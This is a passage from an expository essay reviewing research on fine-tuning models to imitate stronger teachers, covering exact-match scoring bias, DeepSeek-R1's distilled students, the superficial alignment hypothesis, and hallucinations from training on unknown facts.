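Exact matching penalizes chatty answers. If the listed answer is "1995", then "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets no credit. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* by checking answers to 301 of the benchmark's questions by hand. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, got 12.6% right by exact match, but human judges accepted 71.4% of its answers. Adding 64 solved examples to the prompt mostly taught the model to answer in the expected form. Its exact-match score rose to 33.9%, while the share of answers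 that people accepted rose only to 75.8%.

Training on ShareGPT-Mix teaches a student to write long answers, which exact matching can mark wrong even when they contain the correct answer. A drop of 5 to 7 points is therefore weak evidence that the student lost knowledge, and it might even have gained some relative to its base model. The prompt printed in the 2024 version includes an instruction to answer in one or two words, but a student trained on long conversations may not follow it.

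Answer format could also explain the success of NQ-synthetic, whose answers are all a few words long. Meta's own paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports how the base models do on Natural Questions with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples | 64 examples | After training on NQ-synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 22 |
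| LLaMA 13B | 20.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 27 |

Putting five examples in the prompt improved the base models' scores about as much as training on 6,000 pairs from ChatGPT. With 64 examples, LLaMA 13B scored slightly higher than the 31 that Gudibande and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so all the knowledge behind those scores was already in LLaMA.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also leaves unclear how many examples the prompts included, since it describes the test as 3-shot (with three solved examples in the prompt) in its methods and as zero-shot beside its results. Its base scores of 17 and 20 match Meta's zero-shot results. If only the students received the three examples, the comparison overstates what NQ-synthetic added.

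Leaked test questions are a smaller worry. Gudibande et al. used only ten validation questions as seeds, and the test has 3,610 questions, so even if all ten were in the test, they could add at most 0.3 points to the score. The seeds mattered more because they showed what the benchmark's questions and answers look like.

All this weakens the contrast between broad and task-specific imitation, because the scores may mostly reflect how well each dataset's answers fit the marking scheme. It affects the claim that fine-tuning draws out existing knowledge less, since a student model that gains seven points by learning to answer briefly is a good example of that.

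### Other benchmarks and larger base models

Chatty answers can't explain the flat scores on MMLU, because Gudibande et al. checked only which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability. *How Far Can Camels Go?* provides an independent check, using LLaMA 13B and a similar set of ShareGPT conversations.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | Student | ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
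| MMLU, 5 examples in the prompt | 46.4 | 47.7 | 69.9 | 6% |
| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 | 72.2 | 0% |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), with written reasoning | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| Questions in 11 languages, with a passage containing the answer | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |

The five-shot MMLU and single-attempt HumanEval results match those of Gudibande et al., who used the same settings. Without examples in the prompt, the student gains seven points on MMLU, but adding five examples gives the base model more than half of that gain.

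The GSM8K gain is harder to attribute to learning the format, because the prompt already contained eight worked examples and the student still solved almost twice as many problems as the base model. Gudibande and colleagues added GSM8K in 2024 and reported no such improvement. The two studies used different data mixtures, and *Camels* trained for two epochs instead of one, either of which might have affected the results. *Camels* agreed that open models remained well behind ChatGPT, but argued that imitation data can bring significant gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills. For example, about 20,000 coding examples from text-davinci-003 raised the HumanEval score from 16.2 to 21.3, while the ShareGPT conversations had left it unchanged.

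The size of the base model matters too. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 30B's HumanEval score from 22.0 to 28.1 and LLaMA 65B's from 23.5 to 30.8. Gudibande et al. tested no model larger than 13B, so they could not have seen these gains.

Gudibande et al. advise investing in better base models, but they tested only three, and GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in much more than size. *Camels* offers stronger evidence for the same advice. It compares four base models of about 7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Their average scores across six tests ranged from 22.2 for OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, pretrained on 2 trillion. But pretraining LLaMA 7B took thousands of times more computing than Alpaca's fine-tuning, so better pretraining is not necessarily the better use of a small budget, even if it improves the model more.

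Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate its lead. They used only SFT, although a teacher can also provide feedback for reinforcement learning, and they used conversations people had already posted instead of choosing requests that would teach the student most. They also trained on at most 150 million tokens. Lambert's estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude is at least a thousand times larger, and much closer to the scale at which Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation might work.

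## What later evidence says fine-tuning can transfer

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025 DeepSeek tried SFT on a teacher's answers at a much larger scale than Gudibande and colleagues had in 2023. Along with its reasoning model R1, it released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples. The examples average 5,355 tokens (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*), so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 study. The examples are long because most contain a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

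DeepSeek trained the students with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. It owned the teacher and could have used its token probabilities, but it trained the students only on the teacher's text. An outside developer could do the same with any teacher that shows its reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is a US high school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

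| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
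| 32B model trained by reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

An AIME answer is a number, so a confident tone and a tidy layout don't raise the score. Guo and colleagues don't give the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's score, so we can only estimate a range for how much of the gap to R1 the 32B student closed. The share is 91% if the base model solved no AIME problems, and 78% if it already scored 47.0, its score after reinforcement learning. The true figure should lie in between, unless reinforcement learning made the model worse. The student was trained on traces from a version of R1 partway through its training, which scored 74.0, and it came within two points of that score.

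Reinforcement learning on the same 32B base model, for over 10,000 steps, improved it far less than fine-tuning on R1's outputs did. But that fine-tuning required a strong teacher. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero, and only 5,000 to create the fine-tuning examples. That fits Yudkowsky's argument that a competitor can cheaply copy the expensive later stages of training.

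The 1.5B student solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but trails it badly on the other two tests. Its base model specialized in mathematics, and about half of the student's training examples were math problems, while only 1.3% were science questions. A shortage of examples can't explain the coding score, because more than 200,000 of them involved code. A mathematical base model also doesn't explain most of the success on AIME, because the student built on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, scored only five points lower than the 7B student with a mathematical base.

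### What changed after 2023

DeepSeek's students started from better base models than the 2023 students and trained on more answers, which included reasoning and had passed a check for correctness. Three quarters of the data was math and code, so it was also much narrower than ShareGPT conversations. DeepSeek did not test these differences separately, but other results give some idea of how much each matters.

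The base model matters. As one step in making R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned its own 671-billion-parameter base model on the same 800,000 examples. That version scored 78.1 on AIME, 71.2 on GPQA and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench. The same data produced GPQA scores from 33.8 to 71.2, which supports Gudibande and colleagues' advice to invest in base models. The 70B student's scores are harder to attribute to its base model, since it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

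With reasoning traces, SFT trains the student to predict a solution in steps, each following from the ones before, rather than to go straight from a hard problem to a number. The student also learns to write at length on new problems, which itself helps. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. But extra text is not enough, since GPT-4o's score on AIME problems rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 when Guo and colleagues took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. Because the attempts were independent, the model couldn't build on earlier ones, as it can when it goes back and corrects a step within a trace.

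DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much correctness matters by planting errors in the worked solutions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Their base model, which had 1 billion parameters, solved 43.6% of the test problems within two attempts when trained on correct solutions, but only 13.8% on average when every training example had an error in its working or final answer.

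Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to around 60% whether or not the examples had contained errors. Even after SFT on just eight three-line sums with wrong answers, accuracy reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% without any SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly establishes the form of reasoning and that the model learns to reason correctly through reinforcement learning. Their results support this when reinforcement learning follows SFT. DeepSeek's students had no reinforcement learning stage, and sound examples made a threefold difference for a model trained that way. A small model can also solve some school problems by luck, which gives reinforcement learning correct solutions to strengthen. On AIME, DeepSeek's early attempts to train a 7B and a 16B model by reinforcement learning alone brought no meaningful improvement.

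In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples per task. On math, coding and multi-step questions, accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. This pattern must break down before accuracy reaches 100%.

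### Whether SFT adds ability or brings it out

Matching a teacher's score doesn't show where the student's ability came from. Guo and colleagues think that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper LIMA. They had turned a pretrained model into a capable chatbot with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. But "knowledge" and "capabilities" can mean many things, so supporters and critics have often tested different claims.

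Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score with the weights available:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The model doesn't count toward the program's length, but the program must contain everything else it needs, such as a prompt, changes to the weights or a compressed set of training examples. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when the model is available.

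Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that work. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A course in school mathematics would not fit in 545 bytes, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. However, the program's size doesn't reflect the work of finding it, and reaching 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long.

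Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that a small number of examples should be enough for a model to reach its best performance on a task. They found that this held for style but not for reasoning. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GSM8K solutions, formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as they added thousands more. The model improved similarly on a newer set of comparable problems, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the gains.

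Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a higher score may need more information, which is why their definition includes a target score. This makes the two results compatible, but it also weakens the hypothesis. A developer who wants to match a strong teacher cares about the last points of the score, which are the hardest to gain, and under the new definition those points can still require a great deal of training.

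Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from ability inside the model. They took Meta's LLaMA-2 base models and retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The layers that combine information from different parts of the text stayed as they were. They trained this layer to match the probabilities of LLaMA-2-chat, Meta's own instruction-trained version, and measured how much of its advantage they could recover:

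| Test | Average share of the gap closed by the output layer alone |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful and toxic answers | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 78% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58% |

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task is to calculate the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it sets out the calculation properly and gets each of the three costs right, but adds 204, 160 and 330 to make 894 instead of 694. LLaMA-2-chat gets the correct total. Chen and colleagues conclude that instruction training also improves reasoning and the use of context, which the output layer can't do.

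The other 42% of the math gain might still have come from abilities the base model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same method to Olmo3-7B and found that other programs were both shorter and more accurate. They see no reason to count an ability as already present only if a change to the last layer can bring it out.

The evidence that pretraining supplies most of the ability is good for school mathematics but weaker for competition problems. Even if compressed to one bit each, DeepSeek's 4.3 billion training tokens would make a program about a million times as long as the one for GSM8K. A far shorter program might reach the same AIME score, but the results from DeepSeek's students don't show that one exists. Post-training can also raise the best score anyone has found. With the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues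 reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, however long the program, but they reached 82.8% with the post-trained version. SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K training problems in post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

### Training on facts the student does not know

Gudibande and colleagues repeated Schulman's warning that training a student model to state facts it hasn't already learned will teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on one of Google's PaLM 2 base models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

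The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. After each pass through the data, accuracy on new questions roughly followed a straight-line formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it did not already know. It answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly when they stopped training at the best point, but 25.8% once it had memorized all the training facts. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The best stopping point usually came after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Gudibande et al. made only one pass, so this effect probably explains little of their student models' poor results.

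The damage also occurs with real imitation data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples. An automated judge preferred its answers more often than before, but its accuracy on a separate set of facts ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the best level in any of their runs. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions reduced the 7.4-point gap to 1.7 points without making the judge prefer its answers less often.

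Kaplan and colleagues then asked why models lose facts. They taught the model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and about places labeled with random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random codes it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. New facts evidently interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If the cause were the habit of guessing that Schulman described, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm.

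Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their results are strong evidence about forgetting. Schulman's warning, however, was about questions the student could never answer.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. They split human-written training answers into separate claims, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on each one, and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. If too little remained to answer the question, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They then trained one model on these answers and another on the originals, and asked both for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 56.2% with the new answers, up from 36.0% with the originals. By these figures, the number of unsupported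 claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But the number of supported claims also fell by half, and the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the model trained on the originals. The result supports Schulman's view that training answers should match the student model's existing knowledge, which a teacher's answers won't do by default.

The mix of facts in the training data matters, as well as the number of unknown ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies to control exactly what each model had seen. When every example of one kind of fact, such as what people had studied, was new, accuracy on familiar facts of that kind fell by more than half. Keeping some familiar examples of the same kind in the data made the decline much more gradual, and adding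 a few near the end of training restored most of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning can teach some new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining, then asked questions that required combining each event with other information. The number of correct answers rose from 12 to 37 out of 100. A version first trained to answer questions in several steps improved from 27 to 55. But that version got 71 right when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training it on the events.

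### Style without skill

Judges still reward style even when a model lacks the skill being tested. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

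Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, found a more harmful version of the same problem. He wanted small models to check their work and admit uncertainty, so he had three larger open models write 1,085 examples of this behavior and trained Qwen3-0.6B on them. When answers were cut off at 512 tokens, the training appeared to raise the model's score on the HumanEval programming test from 14.6% to 29.9%. With a 1,024-token limit, the score instead fell from 36.0% to 28.0%.

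The student had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that an answer was wrong, it found the right one 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. A larger model trained to discuss French cooking in the same manner included 38% of the required facts, down from 45% before training, even though the training answers stated the facts correctly. Sadasivan suggests that training strengthened the style at the expense of the facts because the style was the same in every example while the facts kept changing.

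The eight-point drop is only about 13 of HumanEval's 164 problems and could partly be chance, but the drops on Sadasivan's other tests make chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. His models had already been through instruction training, so they had more skill to lose than a base model would. He was also trying to teach habits, and many of his examples were written as essays, so a loss of coding skill is not very surprising. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, not much larger than Sadasivan's, became good at competition mathematics after training on over 700 times as many examples, most of them worked solutions with correct answers.
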